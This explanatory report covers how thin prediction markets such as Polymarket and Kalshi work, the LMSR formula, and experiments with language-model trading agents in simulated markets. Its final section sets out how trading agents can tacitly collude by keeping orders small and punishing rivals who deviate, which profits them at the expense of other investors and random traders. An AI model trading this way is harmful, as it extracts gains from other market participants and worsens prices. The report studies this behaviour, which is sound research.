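# Strategic behaviour among competing language-model agents in thin betting markets

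## How thin betting markets work and how language models trade in them

A betting market, or prediction market, is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who wins an election, how warm Miami gets on a given day, or whether a central bank cuts rates. The two largest are Polymarket and Kalshi. Some traders there are now agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) reads market data and decides what to buy or sell. Most contracts on these exchanges attract little trading. Economists call such a market thin. A small order moves its price a lot because few others stand ready to trade.

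When several agents trade in a thin market, each one's orders change the price the others face, and each agent's earnings depend on how the others respond. Few researchers have observed this with real money. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, older kinds of learning algorithm and the history of automated share trading.

### Contracts and order books

The basic product is the binary contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders commonly read its price as a probability, so a contract at 30 cents implies a 30% chance (Feil and Nendel, 2026, *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*). Each contract has an opposite that pays $1 if the event does not happen, so one of each is always worth exactly $1 together. The exchange creates new contracts in these pairs. In the example in Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*, one person bids 60 cents for Yes and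 another bids 40 cents for No. The exchange collects the combined $1 and gives the first person a Yes contract and the second a No contract. After the event, it pays $1 to whoever holds the winning contract, which is called settlement. Anyone who wants to exit before then has to find a buyer.

Buyers and sellers trade through an order book, a list of waiting offers. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the bid, the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader who leaves an offer waiting in the book is a maker, and a trader who accepts it is a taker. Polymarket fills the best-priced offer first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest, a rule that *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes as price-time priority. A taker who was willing to pay more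 than the maker asked pays only the maker's price. In Polymarket's example, someone who bids 55 cents when an offer to sell is waiting at 52 cents pays 52.

The probability Polymarket displays may not be a price at which anyone can trade. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, the site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. When the spread exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

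A market maker is a trader who posts a bid and an ask at the same time and waits for takers to accept them. If takers accept both, the market maker earns the spread. If they accept only one, the market maker holds a position and can lose far more on it than it would have earned from the spread.

### Every gain is someone's loss

The two people who created the pair of contracts above paid in a total of $1 and will get back a total of $1. Selling a contract to a third person changes who bears the result but doesn't change the total payout. Trading is therefore zero-sum before fees and subsidies, and any profit an agent makes comes from other traders' losses.

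Fees push the total below zero. Polymarket began charging them on cryptocurrency contracts in January 2026, on sports in February and on other categories in March (Qin and Yang, 2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*). Takers now pay a rate that depends on the category, with no fee on geopolitics, and makers receive part of the fees as a rebate. For sports, the rebate fell from 25% to 15% of the fees in July (Dubach, 2026, *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*). Subsidies raise the total. In July 2026, according to Feil and Nendel, Polymarket was paying 3.25% a year on eligible positions in certain long-running markets so that traders would be willing to tie up their money until, say, the 2028 presidential election.

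The economist Robin Hanson (2003) argues in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that people who care only about money, and who have already insured themselves against the event, should refuse to bet with one another even when they know something useful, because each must realise that some people's gains are other people's losses. Real markets have more trading than this argument predicts. Hanson suggests this may be because irrationality is widespread or because people bet to show what they know.

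The worry behind a refusal to bet is called adverse selection, the loss a trader suffers because those who accept its offers tend to know more than it does. Suppose a maker thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and bids 48 cents and asks 52 for a contract that pays $1 if it does. The maker earns an average of 2 cents a contract from takers who know nothing and buy as often as they sell. Now suppose one taker in ten already knows the outcome. That taker buys only if the contract will pay $1 and sells only if it will pay nothing, so the maker loses 48 cents either way. Over ten trades, the maker earns 18 cents from the nine uninformed takers and loses 48 cents to the informed one, for a net loss of 30 cents. To break even, the maker must bid 45 cents and ask 55. If half the takers know the outcome, it must bid 25 cents and ask 75.

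The idea that the spread compensates the maker for this risk goes back to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, which *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) treats as one of the foundations of the field. Hanson pointed out that public news exposes an offer waiting in the book just as much as private information does, because somebody will read the news and accept the offer before the maker withdraws it.

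### Trading against a formula

Adverse selection can stop a market from starting. Hanson's example is an event about which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will bet against the one informed person, so the price never picks up what that person knows. His remedy was to replace the human counterparty with a formula that always quotes a price, and to have a sponsor cover the formula's losses. The version that caught on is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. It rests on a cost function:

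C(q) = b · ln( Σ exp(q_i / b) )

Here q_i is the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold so far, the sum runs over all outcomes, and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A purchase costs the value of C after it minus the value of C before it. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of C:

p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b)

The prices of all outcomes add up to 1, and buying an outcome raises its price.

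In a market with two outcomes where nobody has traded yet, both prices are 50%. To raise the price of Yes to 60%, a trader has to move the odds from 1 to 1.5 by buying b · ln 1.5 contracts. With b = 100, that is about 40.5 contracts. C rises from 100 · ln 2 to 100 · ln 2.5, so the trader pays $22.31, or about 55 cents a contract. With b = 10, the same price change takes about 4 contracts and $2.23.

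| | b = 100 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts needed to move the price from 50% to 60% | 40.55 | 4.05 |
| Cost, all of it lost if the event does not happen | $22.31 | $2.23 |
| Profit if the event happens | $18.23 | $1.82 |
| Expected profit if the true chance is 60% | $2.01 | $0.20 |
| Expected loss if the true chance is 50% | $2.04 | $0.20 |
| Sponsor's largest possible loss | $69.31 | $6.93 |

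The constant b therefore sets how thin the market is. In the thin version in the table, a trader can push the price ten points away from the true probability at an expected cost of 20 cents. A trader who knows the true probability can expect to earn only about 20 cents by correcting the price, so there is little incentive to do it.

The last row follows from a formula that *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated markets for combined bets, derives from the cost function. The sponsor's loss is b · ln(closing price / opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurs. The closing price can be at most 1 and the opening price here was one half, so the loss cannot exceed b · ln 2, however many people trade. With n outcomes that all start at the same price, the limit is b · ln n.

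By that identity, the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, which matters once traders respond to one another. Suppose b = 100, the first trader moves Yes from 50% to 60%, and a rival moves it straight back. The sponsor loses nothing whether or not the event happens. The first trader gains $18.23 if it happens and loses $22.31 if it does not, and the rival's result is the exact opposite. The sponsor loses money only if the closing price is closer to the actual outcome than the opening price was, and any other gains traders make come from one another.

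### Why the busy venues use order books

Polymarket started with an automated formula and later switched to an order book. Kalshi also runs an order book, as did the older Iowa Electronic Markets. Aldridge attributes this pattern to the cost of subsidising a formula, which is worth paying when counterparties are scarce but unnecessary once enough traders quote prices to each other in return for the spread. Traders were plentiful by the 2024 US presidential election. Feil and Nendel put trading in the winner market at about $3.7 billion on Polymarket and more than $500 million on Kalshi.

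The two designs also handle news differently. A formula's price cannot move until somebody trades, so whoever hears the news first buys at the old price and the sponsor bears the loss. In an order book, quick makers can protect themselves by cancelling or repricing their offers as soon as they hear the news, and the price may jump without a trade.

The order book has the opposite weakness. Nobody has to make an offer, and in an obscure market often nobody does. Order books suit heavy trading, but exchanges now use them for a very large number of contracts that see almost no trading. Exchanges also list new markets faster than any group of people could follow. Dubach counted 8,759 new markets on Polymarket on a typical day between February and July 2026, and 23,547 on a typical day in August.

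### Measuring thinness

Trading on Polymarket is concentrated in a small share of events. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, analysed 1.14 billion trades worth about $41 billion and found that 1% of events accounted for 64% of the volume. The rest averages just under $20,000 per event over the lifetime of each of the remaining 757,000 or so events. Many events contain several markets, so the typical market sees less than that.

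For a trader, a market is thin when an order will move the price a long way, and low volume alone does not make it so. How far the price moves depends on the spread, the amount waiting in the order book (its depth) and the number of different traders who placed those orders.

The spread is the easiest of these to observe. Using Polymarket's quotes from February to August 2026, Dubach calculated the median spread of each contract on each day. The median across contract-days was 3.8 cents. A quarter of them had a spread of 1 cent or less, and a quarter had 26 cents or more. These figures exclude the fifth of contract-days on which the median spread was either zero or at least 90 cents. The average of 19 cents is misleading because the contracts fall into two groups, one with spreads of a tick or two (a tick is the smallest price step, usually 1 cent) and another with spreads above 50 cents.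 Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down belong to the first group, with a median spread of 1 cent in *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset of such contracts. In the second group, prices give little information about how likely an event is, since a bid of 20 cents and an ask of 75 are compatible with a wide range of estimates.

A spread in cents can also be misleading for unlikely events, because their contracts have low prices. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) sampled 600 Polymarket markets and found a typical spread of 2 cents, or 4% of the price, for contracts near 50 cents, and about 18% of the price for contracts below 10 cents. Someone who bought one of these low-priced contracts and sold it right away would lose nearly a fifth of the stake.

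When an order is larger than the best offer, the price of the remainder depends on the market's depth. In the median market of that sample, the best price level held only 14% of the contracts waiting at the ten best levels, and the rest were at worse prices. The quoted spread therefore understates the cost of any sizeable trade.

Offers in the median market were about as concentrated as if 32 equally large makers had supplied them. In the most concentrated tenth of markets the equivalent was eight or fewer, and at the extreme about three. These figures make the exchange look less concentrated than it is, because the sample left out the quietest markets. It consisted of the 100 most heavily traded markets plus 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades in four weeks. The same makers may well trade in different markets. Qin and Yang found that 1% of maker addresses supplied 84%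 of the volume that makers traded over the whole history of the first Polymarket exchange. One person or firm can also control many addresses, so every count of this kind is an upper limit on the number of independent decision-makers. That number is what matters for tacit coordination, in which traders earn more than competition would allow without ever agreeing to, but nobody can determine it from the public record.

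These measurements describe the setting in which language-model agents operate, but none of them separates agents from other traders, so they do not show how many traders are agents.

### One cycle of an agent

An agent checks the market at intervals rather than continuously. Each time, it reads a description of the situation and decides what to do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a full version of this cycle in *Prediction Arena*. They gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later had them trade on Polymarket as well. The models made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes.

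At the start of each cycle, ordinary software fetched current prices, bids, asks and settlement rules, paid out contracts whose events were over, and assembled a prompt for the model. The prompt listed the agent's cash and open positions, its recent wins and losses, and reminders about mistakes to avoid. The model could then search the web and consult or rewrite its notes from earlier cycles. The instructions suggested that it first estimate the probability, then check which side of the contract wins under which conditions, compare the estimate with the price, and trade only if the expected profit was positive. An agent that puts an event at 60% and finds an ask of 52 cents expects to make 8 cents a contract before fees. Finally, the model issued an order to buy or sell. The software checked that the account had enough money for it and that no more than 15% of the account's value went into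 one market, then passed it to the exchange.

Zhang and colleagues' agents could only take existing offers, so they paid the spread on every trade, often 2 to 5 cents, and never earned it. The ability to leave an order waiting was listed as a future improvement. The agents also based their decisions on prices from the start of the cycle, which could be out of date by the time the order went in.

The same study reports that orders often failed because nobody was offering to trade at the price. This seems at odds with its claim that the agents were too small to influence prices. The 15% cap allowed an agent to put $1,500 of its opening balance into a single market, which is a large amount for an event that turns over $20,000 in its lifetime, although the search tools on Polymarket screened out the least active markets. The trial was not designed to show how agents affect one another, and the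 study lists a market made up only of AI agents among its ideas for future work.

Other designs differ in how much they let the model remember. The agent in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test that replays past markets, used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and ran every five minutes. It received a short summary of cash, positions, best quotes and time left, and could place and cancel orders, but it kept no memory from one step to the next. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents had to update private text files, including a plan for the coming rounds, before they named any price, and they received the files back in the next round. Memory matters for strategy because an agent can punish a rival for undercutting it, or reward one for holding back, only if it has a record of what the rival did, such as notes or a price history.

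### Agents and bots

A bot is any automated trader, whether or not it uses a language model. The typical fast bot is a fixed program that, for example, buys a contract on one exchange whenever the price of bitcoin moves by a set amount on another. It can react in a fraction of a second and does the same thing each time. An agent has to read several pages of text and write out an answer, and in the designs above it does this only once every few minutes. It is therefore too slow to take an outdated offer before a fast bot does. If it leaves its own offers in the book between cycles, fast bots can take them when they become outdated, before the agent can update them.

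A language-model agent can respond to things nobody wrote a rule for, such as an ambiguous settlement clause, a news story, or a rival who seems to be keeping prices up. This flexibility makes it hard to predict from the agents' code how they will behave towards each other.

Many people now ask a language model to write a trading program and then run the program. Such a program is a bot, because the model made its choices before trading began and is not consulted on individual orders. The program will not reconsider its strategy when a competitor changes theirs. Some designs combine a bot with a language model that stays involved. For instance, a model might adjust the settings of a fast program every hour, which lets it decide how the program quotes but leaves each trade to the program alone.

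Outside observers usually can't tell whether a trader is a language-model agent. Polymarket's public record lists the maker's and taker's addresses for each trade, along with the price, amount and time, but an address could belong to a person, a script or an agent. Very fast or very regular trading suggests some kind of bot, while slow trading could come from a person or an agent. Studies based on these records can therefore describe automated traders in general, but researchers can be certain that a language model made a decision only when they run the agents themselves in an experiment.

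## What happens in sandbox markets made up only of agents

In a simulated market, researchers know the right price because they designed the asset. In the experiments below, every participant was a language-model agent and the money was imaginary. Agents generally priced the asset accurately when their instructions stated its value, but often did worse when they had to infer it from one another's behaviour.

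### A share worth exactly 14

Economists have long used one simple market to study bubbles, which occur when prices climb far above what an asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) replaced the people in this market with agents. Twenty copies of the same model traded shares of one asset for 30 periods, after three practice rounds. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. In every period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 units each.

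A share that costs 14 and pays an average of 0.7 per period returns 5%, the same as cash. Its fundamental value, meaning what its payments are worth to someone who simply holds it, is therefore 14 in every period.

Agents traded by call auction. They all submitted orders at the same time, and the software set the single price at which the most shares would change hands. Agents saw past prices and volumes and could leave notes for themselves. Henning and colleagues ran three such markets for each of six models and compared them with 19 markets that had 342 human participants in total.

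| Traders | Average price (value: 14) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | Close to value throughout |
| GPT-4o | 14.94 | Close to value throughout |
| Mistral Large | 15.17 | Small bubble, then a fall below value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | Below value at first, then a recovery |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | Steady rise without a crash |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | Bubble and crash |
| People | 31.31 | Large bubbles, with a highest price of 102 |

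The figures for GPT-3.5 are inconsistent. The paper reports an average price of 16.48 with little variation, which is about 2.5 above the true value of 14, but it also reports an average squared error of 26, which implies a typical gap of about 5. Either way, GPT-3.5's prices were much closer to 14 than people's were.

The agents were given the value of a share. Their instructions included the buy-back price, an example in which three shares fetch 42 even though the last market price was 20, and a warning about paying more than 14 near the end. People received the same facts in a video and could see the buy-back price on screen while they traded, but they still produced bubbles. The experiment is good evidence that these models act on a stated value more reliably than people do, but it can't show whether the models would have found the value without help.

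### Agents that keep to their assigned roles

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, used a similar share but gave the agents, which all ran on GPT-4o, different roles. One might be told to act as a value investor who buys undervalued assets, and another as a market maker. They traded through an order book in which offers could stay open from one round to the next. With an average dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5%, the share was worth $28. Agents saw the dividend and the interest rate, but some had to calculate the value themselves.

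Lopez-Lira varied the price from a tenth of the fundamental value to three and a half times it, keeping everything else the same, to see how closely agents followed their roles. Value investors tended to buy when the price was below value and sell when it was above. Momentum traders, who were told to follow trends, gave less weight to value. Lopez-Lira concludes that agents stick to their assigned strategy even when it loses money. The owner of such an agent therefore can't count on it to abandon a bad strategy.

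Two 15-round markets tested whether agents would correct a wrong starting price when the true value was $28. Each had two agents without a special role, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. The price rose towards $28 in the market that started at $14, but stayed far too high in the one that started at $56. This may be because there were two optimists and no pessimists. The failure to correct a high price may also not be general, since a sample prompt in the same paper shows another market that opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later.

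### Buyers and sellers who know only their own limits

Unlike in those two experiments, no agent in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) could work out the right price alone. The paper repeats a famous experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade a single good. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, spaced evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. This competitive outcome produces the largest possible total gain, $7.50 a round. Traders can't see each other's limits, but Smith's human traders still moved towards $2.00 as they gained experience.

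Struski and colleagues ran five rounds with an order book. At each turn, the software randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded in that round, and that agent could make an offer. The exchange rejected any offer that did not improve on the best one waiting. An agent could accept the best offer on the other side at any time, which ended the round for both parties. A round lasted at most 300 turns. Agents saw the whole history of offers and trades. Each market used copies of one model, and the researchers repeated each market ten times.

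| Traders | Typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, round 1 → 5 | Trades, round 1 → 5 | Share of possible gains achieved, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% → 11.7% | 5.5 → 6.2 | 79% → 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 2.6 → 3.5 | 47% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% → 28.1% | 5.4 → 4.1 | 83% → 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% → 3.5% | 5 → 6 | not given |

Only the markets of GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, improved steadily, as the human market had. GPT-5.4 did worst at completing trades. In its fourth round, agents achieved 36% of the possible gains, about $2.70 out of $7.50.

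The main cause was the agents' habit of improving offers one cent at a time. A buyer who raises the best bid from $1.20 to $1.21 gives up almost nothing, but the next buyer can do the same. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 200 turns, most of a round. GPT-5.4 agents usually didn't trade until the gap had almost disappeared. Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they completed more trades.

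The first offer of an experiment also influenced the other side more than it should have. In almost every GPT-5.4 market, the first agent to respond from the other side immediately offered its own limit price, which left it no profit if the offer was accepted. If a seller moved first, for example, the first buyer could have opened with a low bid and raised it later.

Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. The instructions may also have limited trading. Agents had to buy "at the lowest possible price" or sell at the highest, which gave them a clear reason to hold out. They also did not know how many turns remained, so they had little information about the risk of waiting.

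### Betting on an event with private information

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles Polymarket and Kalshi. Ten GPT-5.2 agents, each with $10,000, traded Yes and No contracts on an event for ten rounds. The order book matched bids for Yes with bids for No, as the real exchanges do. Half the agents were told to tolerate high risk and half to tolerate medium risk.

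The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%, but the agents knew only that it was between 0 and 100%. Each of the ten agents received a private sample of 200 random draws made with the true probability. An agent that saw 12 successes, for example, would estimate about 6%. The market was meant to combine the ten samples into one price.

In the version where the event was four days away, the final price missed the true probability by 2.0 percentage points on average, which is 40% of the value of a contract worth 5 cents. The market did worse than a typical agent could have done alone. Sampling arithmetic gives an expected error of about 1.2 points for an agent that reads only its own sample, and about 0.4 points for someone who pools all ten. Part of the gap comes from using the last trade as the price, since that trade may have happened at either edge of a spread of about 1.3 cents.

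Errors grew as trading went on. The final price was 1.6 points away from the average of the agents' own stated estimates, so it did not reflect what they believed. Maresca suggests that agents increasingly preferred to keep their money for other investments. Results from a second version, in which the event was two years away and a safe alternative paid 8% over the period, fit this explanation. Agents ended that version with only 17% of their wealth in contracts, compared with 75% in the four-day version, and the error rose to 2.8 points. Paying interest on the contracts raised the share to 62% and reduced the error to 2.1 points. But errors also grew in the four-day markets, where the safe alternative paid just 0.044%, so the appeal of other investments can't be the whole explanation.

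*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested more directly how well agents learn from each other's trades. Three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading against the LMSR formula, with b set to 100. The market was thin relative to their wealth, since one agent could push the price from 50% to 99.99% for about £850.

Three hidden signals, each Yes or No, determined whether the contract paid. In the easiest version, each agent saw one signal, and the contract paid if at least two were Yes. If all three are Yes, the first agent sees its own Yes, estimates a 75% chance that the contract will pay, and moves the price to 75%. The second agent can infer from that price that the first saw a Yes, and since its own signal is also Yes, it can raise the price to 100%.

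In the hardest version, each agent saw the two signals that were not its own, and the contract paid only if exactly two of the three signals were Yes. If all three are Yes, every agent sees two Yes signals and starts with an estimate of 50%. The first agent moves the price to 50% and the second leaves it there. The third can then work out that the contract pays nothing, but only by reasoning that the second would have moved the price to 100% if the signal hidden from the third had been No.

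Economic theory predicts that perfectly rational traders would reach the right price in every version. Across 1,772 markets with eight models, the median probability of the correct outcome was almost 100% in the two easiest versions, 73% in the next and 50% in the hardest. In nearly a fifth of the hardest markets, the wrong answer ended with a probability of almost 100%. Galanis then ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models succeeded more often in the three easier versions but no more often in the hardest. When they failed in the hardest version, prices were near 50% instead of strongly favouring the wrong answer.

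### Why the results differ

Henning and colleagues found prices close to value, while Struski and colleagues found markets that worked less well than human ones. Both findings can be right, partly because the studies measured different things. Everyone in Henning's market had the same reason to value a share at 14, so traders lost almost nothing if they failed to trade. When no orders matched, the software still recorded a market price, the midpoint between the best bid and ask. In Struski's market, a buyer and seller who failed to trade lost a real gain. Average prices in that market were not especially bad. GPT-5.4's ranged from $1.82 to $2.13, within 9% of the right price, while GPT-4o's in Henning's market was about 7% too high. The larger failures in Struski's market were that prices varied widely around the average and many worthwhile trades never happened.

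It also matters whether agents can read the value from their instructions. Galanis provides the best evidence, because accuracy fell when the inference became harder and the trading rules and models stayed the same. Henning's agents had an easier task than any in Galanis, since they did not need to learn anything from others.

A value that agents can calculate is not always enough, however. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, asked six agents to forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The agents did not trade. Instead, their forecasts set the price through a formula:

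price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. Agents knew both numbers and could work out a fundamental value of 3 / 0.05 = 60, but they did not know the formula. Their reward depended on the accuracy of their forecasts. If all six keep forecasting 100, the price is about 98 and each earns roughly 1,204 of a possible 1,300 points, nearly as many as if they had all forecast 60. In Henning's market, by contrast, anyone who paid far above 14 and held on was certain to lose money.

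Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of one model in each market. Three models stayed at or very near 60. Four always produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods, and a fifth model did so in 40% of its runs. The other seven produced no bubbles but made biased forecasts. People had formed bubbles in five of six markets under the same rules. A known value seems to keep prices in place more reliably when agents expect to receive that value than when their earnings depend on guessing what others will do.

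The trading rules probably contributed too. In a call auction, compatible orders trade together at one price, so an agent gains little by improving its offer a cent at a time. In Struski's order book, a small improvement put an agent's offer first in the queue. GPT-5.4, which appears in both Struski's and Galanis's experiments, traded readily against a formula that always quotes a price, so its difficulty in the order book came at least partly from having to agree on a price with another agent. Agents can still trade actively in an order book, though. Maresca's ten agents, which could each trade many contracts and all acted in every round, exchanged about $135,000 in a typical four-day market.

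Models differ widely even under identical rules, as the gap between GPT-5.4 and its smaller version shows. These differences can't fully explain the contrast with Henning's results, because no model took part in both experiments. Newer models did better than older ones in most of Galanis's markets, so they are not simply worse. The missing experiment would put the same models through both kinds of trading, with and without the competitive price in their instructions. If GPT-5.4 still moved one cent at a time after being told that this price was $2.00, the problem would lie in how it bargains.

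### Prompts, short rounds and play money

Small changes to an agent can alter the result of a whole market. Qwen3-14B, one of the models that always produced bubbles in Saxena's experiment, stopped doing so when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Encouraging agents to expect accelerating price rises also affected whether bubbles formed. Galanis told some agents to maximise profit over all remaining rounds and others to consider only the current one, but this made no measurable difference to market accuracy, perhaps because the agents showed little ability to plan ahead. Struski and colleagues did not vary their instructions, so it is not known how much the one-cent bidding depended on the prompt.

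Some models may also recognise the experiments from their training data. Several of the stronger models in Saxena's tests could identify the original human study, though none could report how high prices rose in its bubbles. The hardest version of Galanis's market is a disguised form of a well-known logic puzzle about coloured hats. The models could describe the puzzle when he asked, but none appeared to connect it to the market while trading.

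These markets lasted between 3 and 50 rounds and started afresh each time. An agent on Kalshi may trade for weeks, so it has more opportunity to learn how its rivals behave. The sandbox agents traded with play money, so losses didn't force anyone out. The owner of an agent that keeps losing real money will probably change its instructions or switch it off, so the traders who remain may behave differently from a group that a researcher selected. The sandbox markets also had no fast bots to take outdated offers, and no news arrived during trading.

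### What changes when models are mixed

In Saxena's experiment, a market made up of copies of one model usually behaved the same way each time, but mixing models made the outcome much harder to predict. Six different models traded together in 50 runs of the market. Only two of the six formed bubbles among their own copies, yet about half of the mixed markets had one. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm periods.

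Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed their six models, with four agents of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the markets, and the third had a smaller bubble than human traders typically produce. No model gained much from the others. Average final wealth ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, and an agent that never traded could have expected about 674. The models that produced the most accurate prices when trading only with copies of themselves did not earn the most, and GPT-4o finished fifth of six. Three markets are too few to rank the models, and traders have little room to outsmart each other when the share's value is known.

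Ability mattered more where agents had to interpret each other's trades. In Galanis's markets, an agent earned more if its model scored higher on a general index of AI capability, and less if the group's average score was higher. The benefits of variety among agents depend on whether they make different mistakes. The ten agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tended to fail together on hard questions.

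Saxena and colleagues also placed a newcomer among five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how it would respond to a crowd of trend-followers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini each began by forecasting 60, saw that this earned them little, and started to follow the trend. Gemini also tried to predict the other agents' forecasts before making its own. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 mini adapted more cautiously and earned 320, compared with 406 for its Qwen rivals.

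Gemini had an advantage because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which it probably knew from training, since its instructions did not include it. Its success also made the market less stable, with bubbles forming faster and bursting sooner than in a market of six Qwen agents. GPT-5 mini's presence slowed bubbles down. The agents could not communicate, so Gemini had to adjust to its rivals using only the price history.

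## How traders can hold back without agreeing to

An agent that adjusts to its rivals through the price history, as Gemini did among the Qwen agents, might learn to trade less. In a thin market, a large order worsens the price for everyone trading in the same direction. If all the rivals kept their orders small, each would earn more, but each would also be tempted to place larger ones. Economists described this conflict before language models existed, and researchers have since tested whether learning algorithms can resolve it without communicating. Most of the evidence on language models concerns sellers who set prices, and only part of it applies to betting.

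### Why smaller orders earn more

The standard model builds on a 1985 paper by the economist Albert Kyle, whose market had a single informed trader. In the version with several, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while everyone else has only a public estimate. The informed traders submit their orders without seeing each other's. At the same time, other people buy and sell at random, for reasons that have nothing to do with the asset's value. A market maker sees only the total and sets a single price for all of it:

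price = public estimate + λ × total orders

The constant λ is the price impact, the amount by which one extra unit of buying raises the price. Suppose two informed traders know that the asset is worth d more than the public estimate, and they buy x₁ and x₂. Random orders cancel out on average, so the first trader's expected profit is

(d − λ(x₁ + x₂)) · x₁

The part in brackets is the profit per unit, which shrinks with every unit that either trader buys. For a given x₂, the first trader does best by buying (d/λ − x₂)/2. In the competitive outcome, both traders follow this rule and each buys d/(3λ), so neither can gain by changing its order alone. A cartel would maximise joint profit by buying d/(2λ) in total, or d/(4λ) each.

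The market maker chooses λ so that the price is its best estimate of the value given the total order. If the value and the random orders both have a standard deviation of 1 and the traders compete, λ is √2/3, or 0.471. In the table, λ is fixed at that level and d is 1.

| | Order | Share of the gap between public estimate and true value that the price closes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trader, both competing | 0.71 | 67% | 0.236 |
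| Each trader, both in a cartel | 0.53 | 50% | 0.265 |
| A trader who cheats on the cartel | 0.80 | 63% | 0.298 |
| The partner of that cheat | 0.53 | 63% | 0.199 |

Each cartel member earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. The price closes only half of the gap, so it is a worse forecast than under competition. The arrangement is unstable because either trader can raise its profit from 0.265 to 0.298 by ordering more, at its partner's expense. Traders will hold back only if something makes cheating unprofitable or keeps them from discovering that it is profitable.

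The extra profit shrinks if the market maker adapts. At the old λ, the market maker would lose money to the cartel, so it would raise λ to 0.5. Each cartel member would then earn 0.25, only 6% more than in competition. People who trade at random would lose 0.50 per round on average instead of 0.47.

When the same traders meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. A trader who cheats gains 0.033 once but loses 0.029 in every later round if both traders then compete forever. Cheating is therefore profitable only if the trader values a dollar in the next round at less than about 53 cents today. But the threat works only if the other trader notices the cheating. The cheater's extra order moves the price by 0.125, while random orders typically move it by 0.471, so one suspicious price is weak evidence of cheating.

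### Punishment and bad luck

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated an extended version of this market with traders that used Q-learning, an older technique that doesn't involve a language model. A Q-learning trader keeps a table that rates every possible order in every situation. After each round, it moves the rating of the order it just placed slightly towards the profit it earned plus the estimated value of its new situation. It usually places the highest-rated order but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

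Two such traders chose among 15 order sizes. They saw the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but could not communicate. The market also contained investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when the price is low. When there are many of these investors, the market maker sets the price mainly to balance orders and gives less weight to what the orders reveal.

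The traders earned more than competitive profits at every level of random trading that Dou and colleagues tried, for one of two reasons.

When random orders were small and many investors ignored the news, the traders learned to punish. Both kept their orders small as long as the previous price looked normal for that value. If the price had moved too far, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then returned to small orders. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected random order after training. A disturbance of 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect, but disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, which is what a fixed trigger would produce. The traders captured about three quarters of the possible cartel gain, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. This agrees with the worked example, because λ barely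 changes in this version of the market and three quarters of the possible one-eighth gain is about 9%.

When random orders were large, the same programs held back because of a bias in how they learned. Random orders shift the price, which affects a trader's profit in proportion to the size of its own order, so larger orders have more variable results. If a large buy order coincides with heavy random buying and loses money, the program lowers its rating of that order size and stops using it, so the rating never recovers. If the order does well, the program keeps using that size until ordinary results bring the inflated rating back down. Over many rounds, the program therefore discards most of the large order sizes, including some that would have been profitable on average. Both traders end up placing small orders, although neither is deterring the other.

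| | Punishment triggered by prices | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Small random orders and many investors who ignore the news | Large random orders, or few investors who ignore the news |
| Effect of larger random orders on the share of the cartel gain | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Effect of more patient traders | Raises it | Almost none |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore the news | People who trade at random |

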